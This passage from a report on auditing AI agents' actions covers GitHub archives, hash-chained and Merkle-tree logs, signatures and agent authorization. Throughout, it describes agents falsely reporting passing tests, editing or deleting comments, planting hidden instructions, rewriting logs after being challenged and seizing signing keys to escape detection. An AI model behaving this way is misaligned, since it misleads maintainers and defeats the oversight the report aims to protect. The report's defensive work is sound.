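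Push events have also contained less information since 7 October 2025, when GitHub removed commit summaries and the number of commits from them (GitHub, 2025). Brizinov's search relied on pushes with no commits, so it no longer works on new events in its original form. An investigator can still take the old and new commit names from the event, fetch both commits and test whether one descends from the other. GitHub said the same change would make events available almost immediately, whereas they had sometimes taken up to eight hours to appear. That leaves an agent less time to delete something before an archive copies it.

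In the Amazon Q case, GH Archive preserved an angry issue that lkmanka58 had posted and somebody later deleted. It also recorded the creation of the deleted tag, so Zenity Labs could date the tag's creation to about half an hour before the first malicious commit. But the event listed only an automation account, so Zenity Labs could not tell who had triggered it. A search for the pull request that the attacker claimed to have opened in late June returned nothing. The attacker could have lied or used another account, or the archive could have missed the pull request.

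Such gaps occur. go-faster, which develops *gha*, found 319 of 68,952 chunks missing when it processed GH Archive's collection. If each chunk is one hourly file, about 13 days of activity are missing. In *Missing events*, lukaszgryglicki (2023) also reported a pull request whose opening was absent from the archive. GH Archive is good evidence that GitHub published the events it contains, but weak evidence that a missing event was never published.

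Software Heritage can supply the code that GH Archive lacks. It identifies commits by the same hash that Git uses, so an investigator can take the hash from a push event and look it up in Software Heritage. However, the archive may miss a commit that is quickly replaced. If an agent pushes a malicious commit at noon and replaces it at one o'clock, Software Heritage may not visit the repository in between.

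A web archive that saves a page as an image would omit hidden instructions like those the AISI agent left in a bug report. A copy of the underlying text, such as the one in an event or notification, is more likely to include them.

A project's owner may also remove evidence. After the Amazon Q attack, The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* reported that Amazon's cloud division appeared to be deleting the attacker's pull requests and other activity. The deletions may have had sound security reasons, but they left outside researchers without the commit that had exposed the access token. The attacker had already hidden that commit with a force push.

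### Wikipedia and Bluesky

The most serious weakness of GitHub comments is that authors can delete their own earlier wording. Wikipedia does not give its editors that power. Every saved edit to a page creates a numbered revision with a time, an account or temporary identity, and usually a short summary. Anyone can compare two revisions. An editor can reverse an edit, but the reversal becomes another revision and the original remains readable.

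Wikipedia's administrators can use revision deletion to hide a revision's text, its edit summary or its author's name. The entry stays in the page's history with the hidden part struck out, and a public log records the administrator's action. Other administrators can still read the hidden material. For sensitive cases, such as private addresses, a smaller group of users can suppress a revision so that ordinary administrators can't see it either, and the log of those actions is private. Deleting a page removes its history from public view, but administrators can still see it. An agent with an ordinary account would have to persuade an administrator to hide what it wrote.

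This works partly because Wikipedia's pages are shared drafts, and readers expect to see how they developed. People treat comments as their own and may have good reasons to withdraw them. GitHub could still let them do so while protecting evidence, for example by letting maintainers read a deleted revision for 30 days.

The social network Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a set of public rules for storing and exchanging posts. Each account has a repository of records, such as posts and likes, arranged in a tree of hashes. Whenever a record changes, the account's server signs the new root of the tree. Other services can subscribe to a live stream of these signed changes and keep them.

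Suppose an agent posts a false statement on Bluesky and deletes it ten minutes later. The server signs a new root for the account's repository, a tree that no longer contains the post. The current version of the protocol doesn't require a link back to the previous signed state, so the repository may hold no trace of the deletion. An archive that saved the earlier change still has the post, its path through the tree and a signature over the root. Anyone who has the account's public key from that time can check that the key signed a repository containing the post.

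A saved GitHub comment carries no signature, so a reader of GH Archive has to trust that the project copied GitHub's event accurately or compare its file with somebody else's. A reader can check a Bluesky post's signature even if the copy comes from a stranger. The hosting server usually holds the signing key for the user, so the signature ties the post to the account but not to whoever typed it. The post's creation time comes from the user's software and can be false, like the author date in a Git commit.

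### Platform records at the four access levels

At level 1, where the agent controls only its own posts, its original commits are easier to recover than its original comments. The agent can edit a comment that said "All tests pass" and delete the earlier revision. GitHub then still shows that the comment was edited, but not what it said. If the agent force-pushes its branch, GitHub's timeline still shows the old commit's hash, and in most cases the contents can still be retrieved with it. An investigator who needs the comment's original wording has to find it in an email, a webhook message or an archived event. GitHub's record of the account remains useful for attribution until the agent deletes the account, when GitHub reassigns its comments to the placeholder user "ghost".

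At Level 2, the agent controls several accounts or administers a repository. With write access, it can erase revisions of other people's comments as well as its own, including the exact words of a warning. With administrative rights, it can also delete the project's webhook, which stops further copies from reaching the maintainers' server. An organisation's audit log records that deletion, and GitHub's guide describes ways to search and export the log but none to edit it. The log is less useful when the agent uses several accounts, because the owners still have to work out from tokens, addresses or timing that one agent controlled them.

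An agent at level 3 controls the machine and keys that write its own logs, but this gives it no extra control over GitHub's logs. It can falsify the transcript, the local clone and the dates on its commits, but not GitHub's record of when each push arrived. This makes GitHub's logs a valuable second record. However, if the machine also holds a developer's access token, GitHub will record pushes the agent makes with that token under the developer's account, which makes it harder to tell who made them.

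At level 4, whoever keeps the outside record helps the agent. If GitHub helps, emails sent and archive files saved before it changed a record can expose the change, but they can't expose an event that GitHub recorded falsely from the start. If GH Archive's maintainers help by changing an hourly file, a copy downloaded before the change would reveal it.

Evidence of an agent's actions may disappear without any tampering if nobody looks in time. A maintainer who becomes suspicious eight days after a push can no longer find its Git events in the audit log. After 30 days GitHub's public event feed no longer covers the push, and after 180 days the organisation's audit log no longer shows who deleted a comment.

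## How does an append-only log expose a later change?

An organisation that keeps its own log of what its agents did doesn't depend on GitHub's retention periods. But the log may be on a machine that the agent can access, so the organisation needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed it. Append-only logs use hashes for this. Anyone who saves one short hash of the log can later check whether any entry written before the hash was saved has changed.

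### A chain of four entries

Suppose the firm in the earlier example records its agent's actions in a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The hashes below are invented and have two characters each, whereas those made with the common SHA-256 function have 64.

| Entry | What it records | Previous hash it contains | Its own hash | Its own hash after a full rewrite |
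|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the maintainer's question | none | 5c | 5c |
| 2 | Runs half the tests | 5c | d1 | 7e |
| 3 | Posts "All tests pass" | d1 | 90 | 2b |
| 4 | Changes the comment to "The tests I ran pass" | 90 | e8 | 46 |

The agent changes entry 2 to "Runs all the tests". The hash of entry 2 is now 7e, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, d1, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

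The agent can repair this by writing 7e into entry 3, which changes that entry's hash to 2b, and then writing 2b into entry 4. Computing a hash requires no secret, so the rewritten chain passes every check, as the rewritten Git history did. The last entry's hash has changed from e8 to 46, but only someone who saved e8 beforehand can detect this. If the firm emailed e8 to the maintainers at 15:11, they have a checkpoint that no altered version of the four entries will match.

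Deleting the last entry takes even less work, because the first three entries still form a valid chain without entry 4. The agent could also reword entry 4 without changing the others, because no later entry contains its hash. The saved e8 would expose either change.

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested these weaknesses on a log of 10,000 entries, making each kind of change at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, and missed those at the last entry. It exposed the others only because the later hashes were left unchanged. The paper also tested ten forks, each replacing the log from some point onwards with a second, self-consistent version. The chain exposed none of them, but comparing them with checkpoints saved outside the log exposed all ten.

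A checkpoint covers only the entries that existed when the keeper made it. If the firm sends one every hour, an agent that takes over the machine just before the next one is due can rewrite almost an hour of entries.

### Keys that change after every entry

Some machines can't send checkpoints often, such as an electronic wallet that connects to a bank's computer only now and then. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey wanted to protect the entries that such a device wrote before someone broke into it. They published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999.

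Their method uses a message authentication code, or MAC, which is a hash computed with a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid MAC. The device and a trusted computer elsewhere begin by sharing a key, A₁. For each entry, the device then does the following:

1. It adds the entry to a hash chain.
2. It computes a MAC of the chain's latest hash with the current key and stores the MAC beside the entry.
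3. It hashes the key to get the next one, so A₂ = H(A₁), and permanently erases the old key.

An intruder who arrives after the third entry finds A₄ on the device. They can compute A₅ and every later key from A₄, but they can't reverse the hash function to recover A₂, so they can't produce a matching MAC if they rewrite the second entry. The trusted computer still has A₁, so it can derive every key and check every entry.

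This property is called forward security, or forward integrity. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with defining it first and proposing a similar scheme. Forward security protects only entries logged before an intruder takes control of the device. After that, the device will log whatever the intruder wants, and Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can prevent this. An intruder who gets in before the device has replaced the current key can also falsify the entry that key protects.

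It is less clear whether the scheme detects the deletion of a log's last entries. Schneier and Kelsey write that the trusted computer will detect missing entries when the two machines next communicate. Ma and Tsudik disagree, because most systems write entries at irregular intervals, so the trusted computer has no expected number of entries to check against.

Whether the trusted computer detects a deleted entry depends on what the intruder does next. If the intruder deleted the third entry and tried to continue the log, the trusted computer would find a fault, because the next entry would need a MAC made with A₃, which no longer exists. It would also find a fault if the intruder tried to close the log early, because the closing entry needs the same key. But if the intruder writes nothing after the deletion, the log looks like that of a device on which nothing further has happened.

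Ma and Tsudik found another weakness in how people might check the log. Schneier and Kelsey let a reader send the trusted computer only the latest chain hash and its MAC, reasoning that this hash covers everything before it. An intruder holding A₄ can alter the second entry, recompute the chain and add a fourth entry with a valid MAC, so this quick check passes. The MACs beside the second and third entries are now wrong, but this goes unnoticed until the trusted computer checks them one by one.

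Their own remedy is to combine each new signature into a single running signature and erase the separate ones. An intruder who deletes some entries then can't remove those entries' contribution from the running signature, so the shortened log fails verification.

### A Merkle tree with eight entries

Hash chains are also slow to check. To show that the tenth entry belongs to a chain whose checkpoint covers a million, the keeper has to supply data for every entry in between. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the resulting hashes in pairs, until a single hash remains.

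Take a log of eight entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₈:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆), h₇₈ = H(h₇, h₈)

h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)

root = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈)

The root depends on every entry, so it can serve as the checkpoint.

Suppose a maintainer has saved the root and the firm now shows her entry 3, which records the comment "All tests pass". She wants to know whether that entry was really in the log. The firm sends her three hashes, h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈, which together make up an inclusion proof. She hashes entry 3 to get h₃ and works upwards:

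H(h₃, h₄) gives h₃₄

H(h₁₂, h₃₄) gives h₁₋₄

H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈) gives the root

If the result matches the root she saved, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form. She can check this without reading the other seven entries, which may contain the firm's private business. If the firm had changed even one character of entry 3, it would have needed to find other hashes that led to the same root, and in practice nobody can do that.

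A consistency proof shows that a newer log still begins with the whole of an older one. Suppose the maintainer saved her checkpoint when the log had only six entries. The root was then H(h₁₋₄, h₅₆). The log now has eight entries, and the firm sends her h₁₋₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. She makes two calculations:

H(h₁₋₄, h₅₆) must equal the old root

H(h₁₋₄, H(h₅₆, h₇₈)) must equal the new root

The old and new roots are both computed from the same h₁₋₄ and h₅₆, so the first six entries have not changed. If the agent had rewritten entry 2 in the meantime, the new root would depend on a different h₁₋₄, and no single value of h₁₋₄ could produce both roots.

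An inclusion proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles. Eight entries need three hashes and a million need 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for one entry in a million is 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, in a log of 10,000 agent actions, as this pattern predicts.

Crosby and Wallach tested a tree of this kind at a much larger scale. They collected four million entries from 13 of their department's servers and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million. Proofs for randomly chosen entries averaged 3,100 bytes, including search labels as large as the hashes. With a hash chain, the keeper would have had to send an average of 40 million hashes per proof, or roughly 800 megabytes.

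On one processor core of a desktop computer of the time, the program added 1,750 entries a second. Signing a new checkpoint after every entry took 83% of the work, and the rate rose to 10,500 a second if another machine did the signing. The department's servers had produced only about ten entries a second. The program could produce 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries still in memory, but only 32 a second when it had to fetch old entries from all over the disk. The tree nearly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes to a 14-gigabyte log.

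If an investigator wants every entry of a certain type, such as every post on an outside platform, Crosby and Wallach's tree can prove that the keeper has handed over all of them. The recorder flags each such entry when writing it, and every hash higher up the tree carries the flag if anything beneath it does. The keeper can then leave out a branch only if it has no flag. This would stop the keeper from supplying ten harmless comments and holding back an eleventh, provided the recorder logged and flagged all eleven.

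The same flags can show that a keeper deleted only what a policy allowed. In one test, Crosby and Wallach purged everything except the entries from a single server, which left 1.92% of the entries in a tree 2.29% of the original size. Before a purge, auditors have to check any old checkpoints that fall inside the stretch to be deleted, because the keeper can't produce proofs for them afterwards.

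### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest keeper can also show different readers different logs, which is known as a split view. Suppose the firm gives the maintainers a log in which entry 2 is "Runs half the tests" and gives a customer one in which it is "Runs all the tests". Neither reader can discover the deception alone, because each receives valid inclusion proofs and, as long as the firm extends both versions without mixing them up, valid consistency proofs later.

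Readers can discover that a firm has shown them different histories by comparing checkpoints. If two checkpoints cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the firm has shown two histories. If the firm signed both checkpoints, the readers can prove this to anyone else. If the checkpoints cover different numbers of entries, the readers can demand a consistency proof between them, which the firm cannot produce if the histories conflict.

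Certificate Transparency is the best-known system with this problem. A website uses a certificate, a small signed file, to prove its identity to browsers. If a company that issues certificates makes a false one for a bank's website, criminals could use it to impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency therefore puts certificates in public Merkle-tree logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request. A dishonest log operator could try to hide the false certificate from the bank by showing the victim's browser a version of the log that includes it and the bank a version that leaves it out.

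The defence is for outsiders to exchange the checkpoints they receive, which is known as gossip. Independent parties called witnesses make this more systematic by collecting a log's checkpoints, demanding a consistency proof each time and keeping the results for others to compare. A witness needs only hashes, so a firm can use one without revealing what its agents did. Crosby and Wallach show that it is enough for at least one honest party to check each checkpoint, as long as the parties compare what they have. They also suggest publishing checkpoints where everyone sees the same copy.

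Logs of agents' actions often lack this outside audience. Zhang's system runs on one person's computer and can export signed checkpoints, but Zhang acknowledges that split views go undetected unless at least two independent parties compare them. Thousands of organisations have reason to watch certificates, but a small firm's agent log may have no regular readers, so the firm would have to arrange for a witness before anything went wrong.

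### Timestamps and write-once storage

A checkpoint is more useful if outsiders can tell when the keeper made it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed format for agent logs, includes a field for a trusted timestamp. The recorder sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result. Sharif puts the delay at 50 to 200 milliseconds per request and recommends handling entries in batches.

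A timestamp of 15:11 proves that the hashed data existed by 15:11. It doesn't prove that the agent acted at the time given in the entry, because the recorder could have invented the whole entry at 15:10. It also doesn't rule out a second version of the log, so a dishonest firm could get timestamps for both versions and later produce whichever suited it.

Publishing checkpoints at regular intervals establishes the earliest and latest times an entry could have been added. Crosby and Wallach describe a log whose keeper prints its latest checkpoint in a newspaper after each round. If an entry is missing from Monday's checkpoint but present in Tuesday's, it was added between them, and readers who have the proof can verify this without the keeper's help. Every reader of the newspaper also sees the same checkpoint, which makes it harder for the keeper to show different people different versions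 of the log.

All these methods expose a deletion after it happens. Schneier and Kelsey write that preventing one requires storage that physically can't be rewritten, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

Modern write-once products often use ordinary disks and rely on software to refuse changes, so their protection is only as good as that software and the people who administer it. Crosby and Wallach object that the security of these products depends on correct operation, whereas cryptography would make the log's keeper prove that the log was kept correctly. Write-once storage also works well with a Merkle tree. Once part of the tree is full, its hashes never change, so a program can write the entire tree to write-once storage in a fixed order.

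Permanent storage is a problem when a log contains personal data that someone has a legal right to have erased. Sharif's answer is to replace the entry's content with a "tombstone" that records when and why the keeper deleted it. This breaks the hash chain, so the tombstone also stores the original entry's hash, and programs that check the chain accept the break.

An agent that can write to the log could replace an embarrassing entry with a tombstone that gives a privacy law as the reason, and the log would still pass verification. An investigator would see that something was missing, but not whether the deletion was legitimate. The draft's rules for tombstones don't require anyone else to approve them. Zhang plans instead to encrypt entries with a separate key for each entity, such as a person, and destroy that key when necessary. The log's hashes would cover the encrypted text, so they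 would still match after the key was destroyed. This method would also need a rule about who may destroy a key.

### Three designs for agents

All three of these 2026 designs rely on established cryptography. They differ mainly in who writes the record and whether anything leaves the machine.

| Design | What it logs | Where the logger sits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Each proposed tool call, the checks and approvals it went through, and its result | Between the agent and its tools | Research prototype |
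| Zhang's PunkGo | Actions that the agent submits | A separate program on the user's computer | Working open-source program, tested by its author |
| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | Tool calls, decisions and errors, with their content stored as hashes | The agent itself or a separate gateway | Proposal for a standard |

*Agent Flight Recorder* intercepts tool calls and links the log entries in a hash chain. It groups the entries into batches, usually of 100, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and publishes a 32-byte checkpoint on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it.

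Recording added a median of about 48 microseconds per action, far less than most tool calls take. For 100,000 entries in batches of 100, checkpoints would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper network that runs on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The testers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices. An agent that acted once a second could rewrite at most 100 seconds of unpublished history. Cutting the batches to ten entries would reduce that to ten seconds and raise the $2.30 estimate to $22.95.

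The blockchain is most useful when two organisations blame each other's agents and have never agreed on a neutral witness. For a firm's internal audits, the paper recommends a hash chain with write-once storage. Where the parties have already agreed on an auditor, it finds that a timestamping authority or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler. The paper's tests didn't compare the blockchain with any of these alternatives, and they relied mainly on artificial workloads, with only 38 actions from real agent runs.

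Published checkpoints don't help if the firm stops publishing them. Someone has to watch for late checkpoints, though a delay might only mean that the network is down. Readers also need to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, or a dishonest firm could publish a second history from another account.

PunkGo is for people who run agents on their own computers. Its central program, which Zhang calls a kernel, is an ordinary program separate from the operating system's kernel. It checks whether the agent has permission for an action and adds an entry to a Merkle tree. On a fast desktop, it recorded about 400 actions a second, with a median delay of up to 1.3 milliseconds. In one test, Zhang bypassed the program and altered the third of five entries directly in its database. The altered entry no longer matched the tree's original root.

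The agent runs a command itself and then reports the result to PunkGo, including hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that the report has the right format, but not that it is true. Zhang compares this with Certificate Transparency, whose logs record a company's claim to have issued a certificate. The comparison is fair but limited, because a bank can recognise a false certificate for its own website, while an agent's user may have nothing to compare a false report with.

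PunkGo also adds no entry when it refuses an action the agent had no permission to take. Zhang chose this deliberately and says users could add such entries. An investigator would usually want them, because repeated attempts to get past a restriction can reveal what an agent was trying to do.

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail specifies what a log should contain but leaves building one to others. Each session has its own hash chain, and signatures are optional. The August 2026 version adds a field showing whether the recorder wrote an entry before or after the action. An entry recording that a firm's rules blocked a payment is much better evidence if it was written before the payment could have gone through. For agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, the draft recommends a separate recorder with its own key. It lets less trusted agents write their own records, so the agents that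 most need monitoring may produce the weakest evidence.

The format prohibits storing raw inputs and outputs in the log. In the GitHub example, the log would contain a hash of the agent's request to post "All tests pass", but not the text itself. The maintainers could take the wording from a notification email, rebuild the request exactly as the agent sent it and compare its hash with the one in the log. If nobody had kept the wording, they couldn't recover it from the hash.

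Each session should end with a closing entry that gives the number of entries and a hash covering them all, which helps expose a missing ending. But an agent that crashes writes no closing entry, so under the draft, monitoring systems should add one that gives a crash as the cause. An agent that deleted its last entries and then shut itself down could therefore look like one that had crashed. Sharif recommends keeping the session hashes in a separate append-only system, preferably run by someone other than the agent's operator.

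Agent Audit Trail is still a proposal. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, lists Sharif's first version as an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and no working stream has taken it up. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new one replaces it. The IETF asks in its standard notice that drafts be cited only as "work in progress".

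### The log at each access level

An agent that controls only its own posts (level 1) can't change the log. If it rewords its comment on GitHub, the log still has the original request or its hash. The maintainers can rely on that entry if the firm sent a checkpoint to someone outside the firm before the dispute began. Otherwise, they have to trust that the firm hasn't rewritten the log.

Extra GitHub accounts (level 2) don't give the agent access to the log either. If one recorder handles all its tool calls, the log will show the same run posting from both accounts, which readers of the thread couldn't see. At this level, the risk is to logs that get their entries from GitHub. If the agent deletes the webhook that supplies the maintainers' log, the log stops growing but remains valid. The maintainers would notice sooner if their server also checked that a routine test message arrived every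 ten minutes.

Changes are hardest to expose at Level 3, where the agent controls the machine and the keys. Suppose the firm sends a checkpoint to a witness at 14:50 and the agent takes over the machine at 15:00. The checkpoint exposes any change to entries written up to 14:50. Only forward-secure keys help expose changes to entries from the next ten minutes, and they may not reveal that the agent has cut entries off the end of the log. From 15:00 onwards, the agent can write anything. Zhang excludes such attacks because someone with full administrative access could stop PunkGo and rebuild its tree. An agent running under the same user account as PunkGo may be able to reach the database even without administrative access.

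Many coding agents have this control from the start. Forward-secure keys then offer little protection, because the agent can copy the first key before the machine erases it. The agent can also write a false entry at the outset, and the chain will verify, as it did for the false records in the aider experiment. Checkpoints still limit the agent, because it has to write any false entry before the next checkpoint leaves the machine, when it may not yet know what anyone will ask. The agent in the AISI case began rewriting its history only after Demir had challenged it, and by then an hourly checkpoint would already have covered most of the original history.

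Moving the recorder to a separate machine is a stronger defence because the agent can't change entries after sending them. *Agent Flight Recorder* and Zhang both propose, as future work, running the recorder in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Even then, the recorder would miss any action that bypassed it.

At level 4, the agent has the help of whoever keeps the outside checkpoints. A single dishonest witness can approve both versions of a split view, and a dishonest timestamping authority can backdate an entry. If there are several witnesses, the agent needs the help of every one whose checkpoints an investigator might consult. A checkpoint in a newspaper or on a blockchain is even harder to withdraw, because many people have copies.

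Copies of the checkpoint don't preserve the log. If the agent destroys the entries and nobody has kept a second copy, an investigator with the checkpoint can prove that a log existed but can't recover anything that was in it.

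## Do signatures show which agent acted, and for whom?

A checkpoint can prove that a log entry existed by 14:50, but not that the agent named in it carried out the action. Signatures are meant to link the agent to the action. A maintainer who successfully verifies a signed commit learns that someone or something with access to a particular private key signed exactly those bytes. The check doesn't show who controlled the key then, whether the signed statement is true, or what the agent did without signing. How much she can learn about the agent from the signature depends mainly on who holds the key.

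### Keys on the agent's machine

Git users can sign commits with keys they create themselves. For the common types of signature, GitHub checks the commit against the public keys uploaded to the account and marks it "Verified" if one matches, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. By default, an unsigned commit gets no mark. Anyone who opens an account can upload a key, so miraholt31 could have gotten its malicious code marked "Verified". The mark ties a commit to an account, but the name on the account may be invented.

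Signing helps detect false author names. If a user turns on vigilant mode, which is off by default, GitHub labels unsigned commits bearing that user's name "Unverified". If someone else signs a commit that names the user as author, GitHub labels it "Partially verified". Commits from an agent that entered a maintainer's name in its Git settings would therefore get one of these labels, but only if the maintainer had turned on vigilant mode.

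An investigator should also check which key made the signature. GitHub uses its own key to sign commits made in the browser, so an agent logged in to the website can produce a "Verified" commit without holding any signing key. A missing signature may also have a harmless cause. When a maintainer uses "rebase and merge", GitHub creates modified copies of the commits and can't sign them for the original committer.

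GitHub lets developers use one SSH key both to log in and to sign. An agent that obtains such a key can push and sign code as the developer. GitHub's push record and the signature will then agree, but they are not independent evidence, because the same key produced both.

Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, proposes signing a whole agent session. The harness would pack the log, a signature, the public key and a small checking program into one file, which a recipient could verify offline. The log is a hash chain, and Stone computes each row's hash as follows:

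row hash = SHA-256(row number, session, action type, tool name, cost, time, previous row's hash)

This formula leaves out the action's inputs, its outputs and any error message. Suppose a row records that the agent called its comment tool with the input "All tests pass". Someone could later change the stored input to "The tests I ran pass", and every hash and the signature would still match. They could also delete an error message to make a failed action look successful. Stone says a change to any field is detectable, which is wrong for the fields an investigator would most want to read. Adding a hash of the full inputs and outputs to each row would fix this.

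The checking procedure also doesn't confirm that the signature belongs to the log being checked. The first step tests whether the rows form a valid chain. The second tests the signature on a chain hash stored in a separate file, but no step recomputes that hash from the rows. A forger could therefore put a rewritten log beside the original signature file and pass both tests. A careful programmer would recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one. Because the checking program in the bundle comes from the party under investigation, a careful recipient would also use their own copy.

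AIVS is an individual draft from March 2026 that was due to expire in September. Its hash chain, like others, can't reveal that the agent invented a session. Stone acknowledges this, and also that the recorder supplies its own timestamps and that nothing outside the bundle authenticates the public key. The signature is optional. The format also blanks out any input whose name contains "key" or "token", which protects passwords but would remove a search tool's "keywords" too.

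### A revoked key and a backdated signature

Suppose the firm's agent signs commit A, which contains a hidden malicious script, and pushes it to GitHub on 3 March. The firm discovers the script on 5 March and revokes the signing key, telling others to stop trusting it. On 8 March a second malicious commit, B, appears on GitHub with a valid signature from the same key, dated 1 March.

Both signatures still match the public key after the key is revoked. Rejecting everything the key ever signed would discard months of honest work, so the maintainers decide to accept only signatures made before 5 March. To do that, they need to know when each signature was made. But whoever signed B chose the date in the signature, and anyone with a copy of the key could have written "1 March" a week later.

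| | Commit A | Commit B |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the signature | 3 March | 1 March |
| Earliest outside evidence of the signature | 3 March | 8 March |
| Date the firm revoked the key | 5 March | 5 March |
| Proof that the signature predates revocation | Yes | No |

A trusted timestamp provides the outside evidence. If the signer of B had sent the signature's hash to a timestamping authority on 1 March, the maintainers could confirm that the signature existed before the revocation. Without a timestamp, they can't tell whether B is a forgery or a genuine commit that somebody pushed late, so a cautious maintainer has to reject it.

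GitHub now keeps a similar date for commits. When it first verifies a signature, it stores a permanent, uneditable record of the result and the time. If GitHub accepted the signature on B at all, the record would show 8 March. Pushing A to a fork later wouldn't change its date, because GitHub reuses the first record across the repository and its forks. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024) announced the feature in December. Older commits get a record only when GitHub next checks them, so a recent date on an old commit isn't suspicious by itself.

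These records also mean that commit A keeps its "Verified" mark after the firm revokes the key. Under the rule in GitHub's *Improved verification of historic Git commit signatures* (2022), old commits kept the mark unless the owner had revoked the key as compromised. Under the newer rule, they keep it even then. This protects evidence, because an agent can't remove the mark from genuine old commits by revoking their key, but the mark on commit A shows only that the signature was verified on 3 March, and the key may no longer be trusted.

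Timestamps can't settle a dispute about theft because they show only that a signature existed while others still trusted the key. If someone copied the key on 2 March, anything they signed before the revocation could have a genuine timestamp. The firm could also lie and blame a thief for commit A when its own agent had signed it.

### When an identity provider vouches for the signer

The backdated commit was possible because the key remained useful for as long as someone had a copy. Sigstore, a free signing service that many open-source projects use, works with keys that last for minutes:

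1. The signing program creates a new key pair and asks an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, to confirm who is logged in.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
3. The program signs the file and enters the signature and certificate in a public append-only log, which records the time.
4. The program discards the private key.

Anyone checking the file later confirms that the time recorded in the log falls within those ten minutes. A thief who found the key on 8 March couldn't use it to backdate a signature without help from whoever runs the log. To sign anything new, the thief would have to log in as the firm's agent, and the firm could see the resulting certificate in the public log. But the certificate identifies a login, so if the agent works through an employee's account, the certificate names the employee.

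Signed provenance can also cover how source code became a finished program. With in-toto, a framework for checking this process, the project's owner signs a list of the steps and the keys authorized to sign for each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A checker can then confirm that the files produced by one step were the ones used in the next.

SLSA, a related set of security levels, focuses on how software is built. Build level 1 requires a record of how the package was built and from what source. At level 2, a hosted build service signs that record, and at level 3 the service also keeps its signing key away from the project's own build scripts. Both systems are in use, and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, accepts signed provenance.

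Provenance would expose an agent that built a package from secretly altered files and passed it off as the project's official release. It wouldn't have stopped the plan against myNetwork, because if the developers had accepted the malicious pull request, a build service could have signed an accurate record showing that the infected release came from the project's own code.

Neither system records whom an agent was working for. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It builds on OAuth, the common way for people to let one service act for them on another without sharing a password. An employee logs in to an authorization server and approves the access the agent requests. The agent proves its identity to the same server and receives an access token, which it presents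 to the platform.

The token has one field for the agent and another for the employee. In the earlier shared-account example, a platform that logged both fields could distinguish the agent's comments from those the employee typed. When an agent acts on its own behalf, the token names no user, and the investigator has to find out who deployed the agent.

Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to credentials, because a malicious web page could trick it into revealing them. The software that runs the model has to present them instead. They also reject permanent API keys, which anyone can copy and which don't identify the user. An agent's credentials should expire quickly, and the system that issues them can first check what software the agent is running and where.

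A click on "approve" in a chat window doesn't count as authorization here until the agent turns it into a grant, a permission that the authorization server issues. A teaching case by Zhao and colleagues shows why. An agent logs a confirmation under a user's name and then emails an attachment to press@example.net, but the authorization server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, the email breaks the firm's rule that a person must approve each such message through the server. The records can't show whether the user wanted to send it.

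A grant can also be much broader than the action in dispute. Permission to comment on a repository covers a false comment as well as a true one. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the firm's policy therefore requires the grant to name the recipient and the attachment's hash, so that the person approves sending a particular document to a particular address.

Most parts of AIMS are already in use. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by people behind the model, says the industry lacks an agreed way to assemble them. The complete model is still a draft, though it is further along than AIVS. The status page for the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* shows that a working group has adopted that draft and replaced it with its own.

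*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft from August, adapts AIMS for companies that host many agents for each customer. The hosting company signs for each agent under an identifier that it never gives to another agent, so strangers can't take over the identifier as they can a GitHub username. This would also help in a case like AISI's, where agents from several runs shared one account, provided that each agent used its own credentials. The identifier is deliberately opaque, so an investigator would need the hosting company's help to connect it to a customer.

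South and colleagues (2025) had made a similar proposal in a research paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and limits what the agent may do. They also suggest translating instructions in ordinary language into access rules that a computer can enforce. This would give an investigator definite rules to compare with the agent's actions, although the translation could be wrong.

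### Signatures at the receiving platform

An agent's service can sign the web requests it sends so that the receiving platform can recognise them. The service publishes a public key and signs selected parts of each request using the HTTP Message Signatures standard. The version that Kasselman and colleagues describe for agents covers the type of request, the path, a hash of the content and the agent's identity token. The path doesn't include the website's name, so unless the signature also covers that name, someone who captured the request could try sending it to another site. Short expiry times and unique request numbers reduce this risk.

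OpenAI already signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can check such signatures. The platform usually learns which company's service sent the request, but not which customer asked for it. An agent can also leave the signature off and try to pass as a person.

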